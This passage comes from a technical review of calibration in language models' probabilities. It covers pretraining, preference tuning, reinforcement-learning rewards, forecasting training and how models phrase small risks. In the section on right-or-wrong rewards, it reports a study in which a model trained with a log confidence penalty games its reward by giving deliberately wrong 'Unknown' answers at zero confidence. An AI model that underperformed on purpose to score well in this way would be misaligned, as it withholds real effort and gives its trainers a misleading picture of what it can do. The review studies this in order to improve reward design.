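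Developers often deal with excess probability on unlikely tokens by excluding those tokens when the model generates text. For example, top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) interprets such methods as attempts to recover the true distribution of the training text. These methods can reduce a small probability to exactly zero, which makes it risky to estimate a rare event's probability by counting how often it appears in a model's samples.

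### Rare sentences and unexpected words

Older experiments tested whether models' probability estimates were too high or too low. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, created an artificial language. They trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as the language, which let them calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language.

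The new models underestimated the probability of sentences they hadn't seen, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. Some underestimation is unavoidable. If sentences are drawn from the true distribution p and the model's distribution is q, the average error in log probability is exactly −KL(p‖q), which is negative for any imperfect model.

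The probability missing from rare but sensible sentences went to garbled ones, which the researchers made by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. The probability of common sentences was not overestimated. The models were tiny by current standards, but the result is consistent with the excess entropy that Cao and colleagues found in much larger ones.

Comparing models with people gives a similar result for single words. In a cloze test, people fill in the next word of an unfinished sentence, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares cloze probabilities with the token probabilities of Pythia, a family of open base models, on 3,085 sentences with at least 100 human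 answers each.

The best-fitting model, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched people reasonably well on words that about 1% of them gave and on words that nearly all of them gave. For words in between, its probabilities were much too low. Words that 75% of people gave had an average model probability of about 25%. The comparison used only the first token of each word, which can only raise the model's probability, so the true shortfall may be larger. Models of other sizes showed the same pattern, although the larger ones ranked the words more like people did.

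The good match at the low end partly reflects the percentage scale. Jacobs and Grobol also rescaled the model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the words people gave, then converted both the model's and the human probabilities to log-odds. On that scale, the model's probabilities were clearly also too low for rare answers, and perhaps slightly too high for the most common ones. With about 100 answers per sentence, a cloze probability of 1% often means that only one person gave the word, so the human figure is uncertain. People's guesses in a test can also differ from the word frequencies in Pythia's training text, so a mismatch doesn't prove that Pythia is miscalibrated on that text.

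### When the text states the odds

Sometimes the context determines the right probabilities. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, a story about a random draw should continue with "red" just over 50% of the time. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. They tested 12 models from that period on about 200,000 such problems. Some problems were about objects of two colors, some were short stories (for example, about which kind of tree lightning struck), and others asked for a number drawn uniformly from a range. They instructed the tuned models to match their token probabilities to the stated odds.

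The tuned models did badly. On the color problems, a rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous color had an average distance of 0.15 from the correct probabilities, compared with 0.30 for the best model, GPT-3.5. The tuned models erred mostly by putting too much probability on one option.

Irrelevant details, such as the order of the colors, often affected the models' answers more than the numbers did. When the text listed purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini favored purple in all 100 combinations of numbers. With 51 purple and 98 white marbles, it assigned purple a probability of 99.8%, although the correct figure was 34%. When the text listed white first, GPT-4o-mini tended to favor the more numerous color instead. Llama-3.1-8B often favored whichever color came second.

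The evidence about base models is more mixed. On the color problems, base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colors because the sentence could continue in many other ways. This makes their calibration hard to judge. Their errors were larger when one of the two numbers was much more common in web text than the other. On the uniform draws, the base models gave their top number 28% on average, close to the ideal of 23%, while the tuned versions gave it 66%.

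These problems don't test extreme probabilities, because the rarer color and each number in the uniform draws always had at least a 9% chance. It is therefore still unknown whether a model would give the right token probability to drawing the only red marble among a thousand.

### Why a calibrated next token can still misstate a risk

Lovering and colleagues measured the probabilities that models give to outcome words such as "red". When a model states a risk, the next token is a number. If a base model's token probabilities are calibrated and it gives "2%" a 30% chance of coming next in many contexts, then about 30% of those texts continue with "2%". This calibration is to what people write, so it doesn't guarantee that the events happen 2% of the time.

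Suppose many texts discuss the annual flood risk of houses whose true risk is 0.2%. If 60% of the writers put the risk at 1%, 30% at 2% and 10% at 0.1%, a perfectly calibrated base model would produce each number as often as the writers do. The average risk it stated would be 1.2%, six times the true one. Its cross-entropy loss would already be as low as possible, so pretraining on these texts would not correct the overestimate.

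The effect of pretraining depends on who wrote the text. A model that imitates weather forecasts might inherit the forecasters' good calibration, while one that imitates alarming news reports might inherit their exaggeration. Models might also pick up people's preference for round numbers. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect models to be miscalibrated on a set of questions about common misconceptions, because such questions don't match the training text in the way their theory requires.

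The claim that base models inherit people's errors about risk is an inference from the training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues did not study stated probabilities. One could test the inference by describing the same house and river in the style of an insurer's report and in the style of a tabloid story. If the inference is right, a base model should state a different flood risk for each.

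## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning change

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in text, while preference tuning and reinforcement learning reward it for answers that score well. A model can often raise its score by concentrating its probability on one favored answer, even if the probabilities it learned in pretraining were correct.

### The tuned distribution

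In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer y a reward r(y). Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard objective. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution of answers π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

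Here π_ref is the reference model, meaning the model before this stage, and the constant β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The solution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This is the best distribution because the objective equals a constant minus β · KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π = π*. For two answers A and B, it follows that

ln(π*(A)/π*(B)) = ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

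Tuning therefore shifts the log-odds by the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 70%, or log-odds of 0.85. With a reward gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the shift is 5, so the new log-odds are 5.85 and A's probability is about 99.7%. If the 70% was calibrated, B is still right 30% of the time, but the model now gives it a probability of 0.3%.

A reward gap of 0.5 is modest. In the usual reward model, the gap equals the log-odds that a person prefers A to B, so 0.5 means that 62% of people prefer A. Dividing by 0.1 multiplies those log-odds by ten. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. If 51% of people prefer one answer and there is no penalty for leaving the reference model, the best policy always gives that answer.

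In experiments, a different penalty, derived to make the model's distribution match people's preferences, reduced the mismatch by about 29% for one model and 41% for another. But matching preferences is not the same as calibration, since an answer that 70% of people prefer need not have a 70% chance of being right. The formula also describes the end point of training, but developers often stop earlier.

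### Shifting the odds or steepening them

The effect on calibration depends on how the reward gap varies between questions. The table shows how the probability of "yes" changes under two kinds of reward when β = 0.1.

| Before tuning | "Yes" always earns 0.1 more | Gap is 0.1 times the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.8% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

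In the middle column, every log-odds moves up by 1. If the model was calibrated before, its calibration slope stays at 1, but it now overestimates the probability of "yes", including for rare events. In the right column, every log-odds doubles. The calibration slope falls to 0.5, and the model underestimates rare events. The doubling could happen if people tend to prefer the answers to which the model already gave higher probabilities, which is plausible because both often favor the correct answer.

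Reward gaps can also vary for irrelevant reasons, such as the style of an answer. This variation scatters the log-odds around their correct values, which makes the probabilities too extreme on average.

Tuning can make a model hedge or be overconfident when it states a risk, depending on which numbers people reward. In the earlier flood example, the true risk was 0.2%, and a base model imitating its sources wrote "1%" 60% of the time, "2%" 30% of the time and "0.1%" 10% of the time. If "2%" gets a reward 0.5 higher than the other two, the tuned model writes it 98% of the time, and the average stated risk rises from 1.2% to almost 2%. If "0.1%" gets the higher reward instead, the average falls to 0.17%.

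### Models before and after tuning

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) and Tian and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence that tuning made token probabilities less well calibrated, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026). Tian and colleagues also found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, which was a practical reason to ask models for their confidence as a number.

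Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, using the token probabilities of all four options. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised the ECE from 6.2 points to 19.3. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a text into a user's and an assistant's turns, raised it to 22.0. The increase varied widely between models. With the template, the ECE went from 4.0 to 13.7 points for Qwen3-30B and from 6.2 to 42.1 for Gemma 3-4B.

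The tuned versions had gone through several stages of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues made a narrower comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model, the second had also trained on example answers, and the third had then gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO model was clearly the worst calibrated. This fits the theory, because the first two had trained only with cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, but the comparison covers only one family of models. Tuning doesn't always cause overconfidence. On grade-school math problems, tuned models that reasoned before answering were underconfident.

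Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the miscalibration to preference collapse. They argue that a model trained to favor one of two answers does the same on multiple-choice questions, putting most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. They tested four models tuned with RLHF or DPO, whose calibration errors ranged from 14.2 to 20.1 points. Further cross-entropy training on the correct answers to 3,000 questions reduced the errors to between 2.4 and 6.5 points on similar questions. On a separate science test, the errors fell from between 8.5 and 13.3 points to between 2.3 and 6.9. Accuracy rose slightly.

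The repair worked, but its success is only weak evidence for the diagnosis, because training on correct answers with a proper scoring rule should reduce overconfidence whatever the cause. The researchers also chose these models because they were badly calibrated, and they mention that the official Llama-3.1-8B did reasonably well in their tests.

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant, which would undo the damage to calibration if tuning had multiplied all log-odds by the same factor. In the same experiments, a constant fitted on one group of questions cut Mistral-7B's error from 20.1 to 8.0 points on similar questions, but only from 13.2 to 9.9 on the science test. For Vicuna-7B, the method worked well on both. The factor apparently differs between subjects, at least for some models.

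*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to spread its probability more evenly while still answering correctly. This makes sense for overconfident models, but a model that already gives 4% to events with a 1% chance would get worse if the training moved its probabilities closer to 50%.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were that each of the four answer options was correct, one option at a time. When the models replied with a percentage, the average calibration error was 39 points for the base versions and 61 for the tuned versions with the chat template. Stated confidence was much worse calibrated than token probabilities, the opposite of what Tian and colleagues had found.

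The design may explain part of the conflict. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gives "90%" for every option is off by 65 points, even though 90% might be reasonable for the option it would have chosen. If nearly all the errors were in this direction, an error of 61 points means that the tuned models' stated confidence averaged about 86% for claims that were true 25% of the time. In the terms used here, that is mainly a lean toward "yes" rather than overconfidence.

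The models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. The researchers put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the models how likely it was to be correct. Placing it in the assistant's turn raised the stated percentage by 18 points on average. The increase was 16 points for P(True), the token-based measure, and 27 points when the models chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Calibration was worse in the assistant's turn for every model and method, though a few differences were not statistically significant. Users can therefore reduce the overconfidence by presenting a model's answer as their own before asking how likely it is to be correct.

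*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared six answers to one wording of a question with one answer to each of six paraphrases. Variation across the paraphrases predicted whether an answer was correct better than variation across repeated answers to the same wording. The measure used reflects only whether uncertainty is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so the result doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated.

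Preference tuning could amplify such effects. With β = 0.1, a wording change that alters the reward gap by 0.1 shifts the log-odds by 1, enough to turn 70% into 86% or 1% into 2.7%. This follows from the formula, and Cox and colleagues did not design their experiment to test it.

### From multiple choice to rare events

Nearly all of these studies measure confidence in answers, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Each option on a four-way question has a 25% chance of being correct on average, and the calibration measures use ten bins, so confusing 0.1% with 5% would hardly show. A question about whether there will be a flood next year also has no correct answer yet for the model to know.

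The derivation applies to stated risks, because "2%" is an answer like any other, so it is reasonable to expect that tuning can disturb their calibration. But the direction of the error can't be inferred from a model's confidence in answer options. Overconfidence in a chosen option suggests that stated risks will be too extreme, while high confidence in every option suggests that small risks will be too high. Models trained on the outcomes of uncertain events provide better evidence.

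### Right-or-wrong rewards

Many developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose X has a 60% chance of being the correct answer and Y has a 40% chance. A model that always answers X is right 60% of the time, while a model that answers X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time is right only 52% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the token probability of X toward 100%. The reward does not depend on any confidence the model states.

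*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this kind of training will produce overconfidence and describes a simple alternative. If p is the probability the model gave to the option it picked, the reward is 1 − p when the option is right and −p when it is wrong. On average, training then follows the gradient of the Brier score. In the example, the average push on X's probability falls to zero at 60%.

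Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested a reward for stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs so that many answers were uncertain. One version received the right-or-wrong reward alone. For the other, they subtracted the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence q:

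reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE on similar questions | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training that rewards answers only for being correct seems to have improved calibration on similar questions only because it raised accuracy. The trained model's calibration error was 0.37, the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding a Brier penalty corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy, but it helped much less on other subjects, where the average error was still 0.21.

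The form of the penalty matters because a model can influence whether its own answer is right. If an answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states exactly that, the expected reward with the Brier penalty is p − p(1 − p) = p². Better answers therefore always earn more. With the log penalty, the expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For p = 60%, this is about −0.07. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero earns about 0, which is more than the expected reward for a real attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

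Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this behavior in a 3-billion-parameter model. On questions with missing paragraphs, replacing the right-or-wrong reward with one that included the log penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on the easy questions and from 21% to 2% on the hard ones. Some answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Reducing the weight of the log penalty to about 0.19 prevented the problem. When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, with no added reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to almost zero.

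### Training forecasters with scoring rules

A model that forecasts floods can't increase its reward this way, because its answer doesn't affect the river. But rewards based on scoring rules have other weaknesses when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 0.1%, and a model in training sometimes answers 0.1% and sometimes 1%. The table shows how much more reward it gets for answering 0.1%.

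| Outcome | How often | Brier reward | Log reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 99.9% | +0.0001 | +0.009 |
| Flood | 0.1% | −0.018 | −2.3 |

In the earlier comparison of the two scores, the correct answer earns only about 0.00008 more on average under the Brier reward, so training does almost nothing to favor it. On a question with a 50% chance, the rewards for saying 50% and 60% differ by about 0.1 after a single outcome, and the outcome determines which answer earns more. When training mixes the two kinds of question, random variation in reward from the second kind can easily outweigh the signal from the first.

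The log reward gives a much stronger signal, but a single flood then lowers the total reward by about as much as 250 dry years raise it. A few wrongly recorded outcomes could therefore dominate training, which would teach the model to overestimate rare events.

The training algorithm can also undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version first divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the true chance of a flood in a given year is 1% and the model has sampled two forecasts, 1% and 0.1%. The 0.1% forecast scores slightly better in a dry year and far worse in a flood year. With only two forecasts, the division turns any difference, however large, into +1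 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The 0.1% forecast therefore receives +1 in 99 years out of 100 on average and −1 in the other, so training pushes the model toward zero.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this overconfidence with a log reward in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, the model could state any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, taught it to say 1% for every event with a true chance below 50% and 99% for every event with a chance above 50%. The calibration error was 24 points with the division and less than 1 point without it. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether altering a gene would strongly affect cells in a laboratory experiment. The error was 29 points with the division and about 4 without it.

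Forecasts of world events show a similar pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions, using a Brier reward. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. On whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, its reasoning put the probability at "almost zero", but its final answer was 0. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts fell in those ranges. This removed the worst excesses, but a smaller share of extreme forecasts is not in itself an improvement, since such forecasts are right for some questions.

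Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) compare rewards most directly in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions about news events, without the division, and tested it on 965 others. The calibration error was 11.0 points before training, 5.7 after training with the Brier reward and 4.3 with the log reward. A scoring rule that gives extra weight to errors at low probabilities reduced the error to 4.5, while one that concentrates on probabilities near 50% reduced it only to 9.5.

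The advantage of the log reward over the Brier reward is uncertain. In three further runs of each, the errors ranged from 3.1 to 6.3 points for log and from 5.9 to 7.3 for Brier. It is clearer that the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. Calibration also improved, so the original model had probably been giving many unlikely events too high a probability.

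These results still provide little evidence about probabilities below 1%. About 28% of the test questions resolved "yes", and the calibration measure again used ten bins. The researchers also treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% to keep the log penalty finite. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents mainly with a Brier reward, points out that a log score with such a floor is not exactly proper. Forecasts of 0%, 0.01% and 0.1% all get the same reward, so this training can't teach a model to distinguish a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-1,000 risk.

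## How a model turns uncertainty into a number or a word

A model that has learned accurate information about a small risk can still give a wrong answer, because it has to express that information as a number or a phrase. Noise can push small probabilities up, and rounding can erase the difference between 2% and 0.2%. Readers may also take a phrase such as "very unlikely" to mean a different probability from the one the model used it to express.

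### A pull toward the middle

Near zero, errors are lopsided. An estimate of a 1% risk can be many points too high but at most one point too low, so random errors tend to raise the average. The Bayesian sampler, a theory from psychology about how people judge probabilities, gives this effect an exact form. It assumes that a person recalls or imagines N cases, counts how many include the event, and combines the count with a prior belief centered on 50%. If x cases include the event and the prior is a Beta(β, β) distribution, the estimate is (x + β)/(N + 2β). When the underlying probability is p, the average is

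expected estimate = (N·p + β)/(N + 2β).

The prior acts like 2β extra cases, half of which include the event. With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 1% becomes (0.1 + 1)/12, or about 9%. The table shows how this effect weakens as N grows, with β fixed at 1.

| Underlying probability | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
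| 10% | 16.7% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With ten cases, the average estimates for risks of 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point. Single estimates are even less informative. The event is absent from all ten cases 90% of the time when the risk is 1%, and 99% of the time when it is 0.1%. The estimate is then 1/12, or 8.3%, for both risks, so no later adjustment of that number can distinguish them.

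A rival theory, probability theory plus noise, does not use a prior. It assumes that people sometimes misread a case, counting an event that didn't occur or overlooking one that did. If this happens at a rate d, the average estimate is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d. With d = 1/12, a 1% risk again becomes 9.2%. Both theories describe how people judge an unknown probability, which is a different task from weighing known odds in a gamble.

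Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They didn't need to know the true probabilities, because they used combinations of answers that must equal zero, such as

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

Under the Bayesian sampler, each answer contains an extra β/(N + 2β). Here we add two answers and subtract one, so one of these extra terms remains, equal to 8.3 percentage points when N = 10 and β = 1. A combination with equal numbers of added and subtracted answers should average zero, and one with two more added than subtracted should be off by twice as much.

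The questions covered 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. All four models deviated from zero in the predicted pattern, as people do, but the larger models deviated less. When the researchers repeated a question, the answers varied most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%, which the sampler also predicts.

This is weak evidence for the mechanism. As Zhu and Griffiths point out, someone who answered 50% to everything would produce similar deviations. A model biased toward "yes" would too, although asking about both an event and its complement could reveal that bias. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the sampler to the noise theory because other researchers have described next-word prediction as a form of Bayesian inference, but their own results fit both.

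### Coherence in newer models

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that the consistency of a model's probabilities depends heavily on whether it can see its earlier answers. The study asked three models about future events and checked their answers against three rules: the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%, a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one, and two wordings of the same event must get the same probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, nearly every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan by a certain date, and 88% to there being none.

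One of the examples is close to the extreme range. Gemini gave a 3% probability to at least 1,000 deaths in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, but 10% when the question was whether the death toll would "reach four figures", a difference of 1.3 in log-odds. Two other models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, gave 20% for the first wording and 10% for the second, so the wording changed the answers substantially but not in a consistent direction.

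When the questions came in a single chat, Gemini's violations fell to 10% of the scenarios and Gemma's to one scenario in 30. The answers didn't necessarily become more accurate, because a model that has already said 10% can stay consistent by repeating it, even if the true probability is 1%. Filbry and colleagues counted every deviation as a violation, however small, so their rates don't measure the size of the deviations.

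In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) used the law of total probability to measure the size of the inconsistencies in seven models. Suppose a news source has a 70% chance of being careful, and its reports are right 90% of the time if it is careful and 50% if it is careless. The chance that a report is right must then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. Potash gave each model records from which to infer such probabilities, asked for each one in a separate call, and compared the model's direct answer for the overall probability with the value calculated from its other answers.

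The average gap was 0.08 in log-odds for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. It was largest for Claude Haiku 5.5, at 0.37. The shift from 1% to 9.2% in the earlier example is 2.3. But Potash included only questions whose true answers were between 10% and 90%, so the results don't show how large the gaps are for rare events.

Some of the gaps depended on how the question was worded, while others persisted across three wordings. The persistent gaps mostly varied from question to question. Their small average bias also differed between models, with Haiku's direct answers too high relative to the parts and Gemini 3.8 Flash's too low. A single correction for all models would therefore not work. The gaps are still a useful warning sign, because every model tended to be less accurate on questions where its gap was larger.

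### Many small alternatives

With only two outcomes, a pull toward the middle leaves the total at 100%, since 1% becomes 9% and 99% becomes 91%. With more alternatives, the total is too high. If exactly one of k outcomes must happen and the Bayesian sampler estimates each separately, the expected total is

(N + k·β)/(N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, the total is 100% for two outcomes, 167% for ten and 917% for a hundred. In the earlier conclave example, such a forecaster would give each of 100 equally likely cardinals about a 9% chance of becoming pope.

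The same thing happens when someone splits a risk into causes. Suppose a house has a 1% chance of flooding, made up of ten mutually exclusive causes with a 0.1% chance each. The sampler's answers average 9.2% for flooding as a whole and 8.4% for each cause, so the ten causes add up to 84%. Any lower limit on the answers has a similar effect. If a model never gives a probability below 1%, its probabilities for 1,000 alternatives will add up to at least 1,000%.

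There is some evidence that language models make this mistake. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) cites work by Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2026) in which models listed several possible answers to a question and gave a confidence for each. The confidences often added up to more than 100%.

GPT-5 did much better in a study of four alternatives. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared it with 553 Americans who had judged the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in various states before the 2020 election. Two states have four possible combinations of winners, whose probabilities should total 100%. People's totals were off by an average of 125 percentage points, and GPT-5's by about 0.1. The Bayesian sampler with β = 1 would need about 1,850 samples to produce an excess that small.

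A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 had its seven most recent answers in context, so it could often choose the next one to make the total right. The study therefore doesn't show what GPT-5 would do with a hundred rare alternatives in separate chats. GPT-5 also wasn't fully coherent. In 18.8% of the questions about two outcomes happening together, it gave the pair a higher probability than one of the outcomes alone, compared with 58.5% for people.

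### Round numbers and end points

Models tend to answer in round numbers. Jhang cites Xiong and colleagues (2024), who found that most of the confidence levels that models stated were multiples of 5 and most were between 80% and 100%. If a model rounds to the nearest multiple of 5, flood risks of 2% and 0.2% both become 0%, while a risk of 3% becomes 5%. Rounding to whole percentages preserves the 2%, but the 0.2% still becomes 0%, or 1% if the model avoids saying zero. Rounding can make an estimate too low or too high. An answer of 0% rules out something that can happen, and an answer of 1% for a 1-in-10,000 risk is 100 times too high.

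Researchers sometimes impose this rounding themselves. Imannezhad and colleagues asked for whole numbers from 0 to 100, and so did Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. No model in these studies could have answered 0.2%. Potash accepted finer answers but treated those below 1% as 1% and those above 99% as 99%, to keep the log-odds finite. Depending on the model, 7% to 10% of answers were at or beyond these limits.

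Asking for several estimates is one way to get fewer extreme answers. Jhang described everyday situations to models and asked how likely a statement about each one was, before and after giving them a new piece of information. For example, wet ground suggests that it has rained, but a water festival nearby makes that less likely. Jhang asked for either a single percentage or five percentages with weights that add up to 1, and took the weighted average of the five. The table shows the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%, and how far the new information moved the answers in the right direction.

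| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 model configurations that Jhang tested when the models gave five estimates instead of one. But the two small models became much less responsive to evidence. Qwen3-8B had often repeated its earlier number after receiving new information when it gave one estimate, and it rarely did so when it gave five. However, it moved in the wrong direction about twice as often with five estimates, so some of the apparent precision was noise.

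Averaging almost always moves answers away from 0% and 100%. If a model gives 90% of the weight to an estimate of 1% and the other 10% to an estimate of 20%, the average is 2.9%. This is the right answer if the weights reflect real uncertainty about the risk, but it is a distortion if the model added the 20% estimate only to fill out the list. The spread of the estimates also limits how low their average can be. Qwen3-8B's estimates typically had a standard deviation of 16 points, and percentages with that much spread can't average less than about 2.7%. Using only the highest-weighted estimate preserved more of Qwen3-8B's responsiveness, with a movement of 14.0 points.

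A short explanation before the answer also reduced the share of extreme answers, from 13% to 9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 18% to 11% for GPT-4.1-mini. The situations have no known true probabilities, so these results don't show whether any of the changes improved calibration. Jhang also cites a comparison by Kamath and colleagues (2026), in which reasoning models gave middling probabilities less often than people did. This is the opposite of the pull toward the middle that the Bayesian sampler predicts, so the sampler can't be the full explanation.

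All of Jhang's formats used percentages, so they don't test the effect of asking for odds or for a frequency such as "1 in 10,000". In principle, a frequency should help with tiny risks. If a model rounds its answers to the nearest of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on, measured on a logarithmic scale, the rounding never changes an answer by more than a factor of about 3.2. Rounded to whole percentages, the same risks become 0% or 1%. But a finer scale only helps if the model can tell such small risks apart. A model that can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 might pick whichever figure is more common in its training text. A direct test would ask the same model the same questions in each format, using events whose frequencies are known and well below 1%.

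### How people and models read words for small probabilities

Everyday language has few words for extreme probabilities. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined psychology studies of how people interpret 115 expressions. These are some of the averages:

| Expression | Average human reading |
|---|---|
| Small chance | 29% |
| Unlikely | 20% |
| Very low chance | 14% |
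| Very unlikely | 12% |
| Rare | 7% |
| Highly improbable | 5% |
| Impossible | 0% |

"Impossible" is the only one of the 115 expressions with an average below 5%. If a model describes a flood risk as "very unlikely", a typical reader would therefore take that to mean about 12%, whether the model's estimate is 2% or 0.2%. Some of the averages are based on few ratings. The average for "very low chance" comes from 27, compared with 1,752 for "unlikely".

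The meaning of a phrase also depends on the event. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews studies in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. When two events are equally common, people read it as higher for the one with worse consequences. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean less than 20% for a rare flood because it is rare, or more than 20% because it is serious.

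Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what number each of 11 probability expressions stands for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people, and their numbers agreed with people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most models gave higher numbers than people for "unlikely" and "improbable", and the models as a group also gave higher numbers for "likely" and "probable".

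Models' readings of "unlikely" and "likely" are on average about 5 points higher than people's, since the two readings add up to about 96% for models and 85% for people. For "very unlikely" and "very likely", the totals are 96% and 93%, an average difference of only 1 or 2 points per word. The upward shift may be about 2 points larger on average for negative words than for positive ones, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

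If models also use words in this way when they write, readers will underestimate the risks that models describe. If a model writes "unlikely" to mean 25%, most people will take it to mean about 20%. Asking the models to explain their readings made the numbers more stable but didn't remove the shift. It also caused some strange errors. For example, GPT-OSS-20B once answered 1% for "almost certain" because it had estimated how often the text of the question would occur in ordinary writing.

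The 11 expressions did not include "rare" or "very low chance". Duan and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people on a different set of expressions, none of which describes a low probability, and got a very different result. They fitted a probability to each expression based on how it was used. For GPT-4o, the probabilities were 68% for "almost certain", 36% for "very likely" and 0% for "likely". For people, "almost certain" was 92% and "very likely" was 85%.

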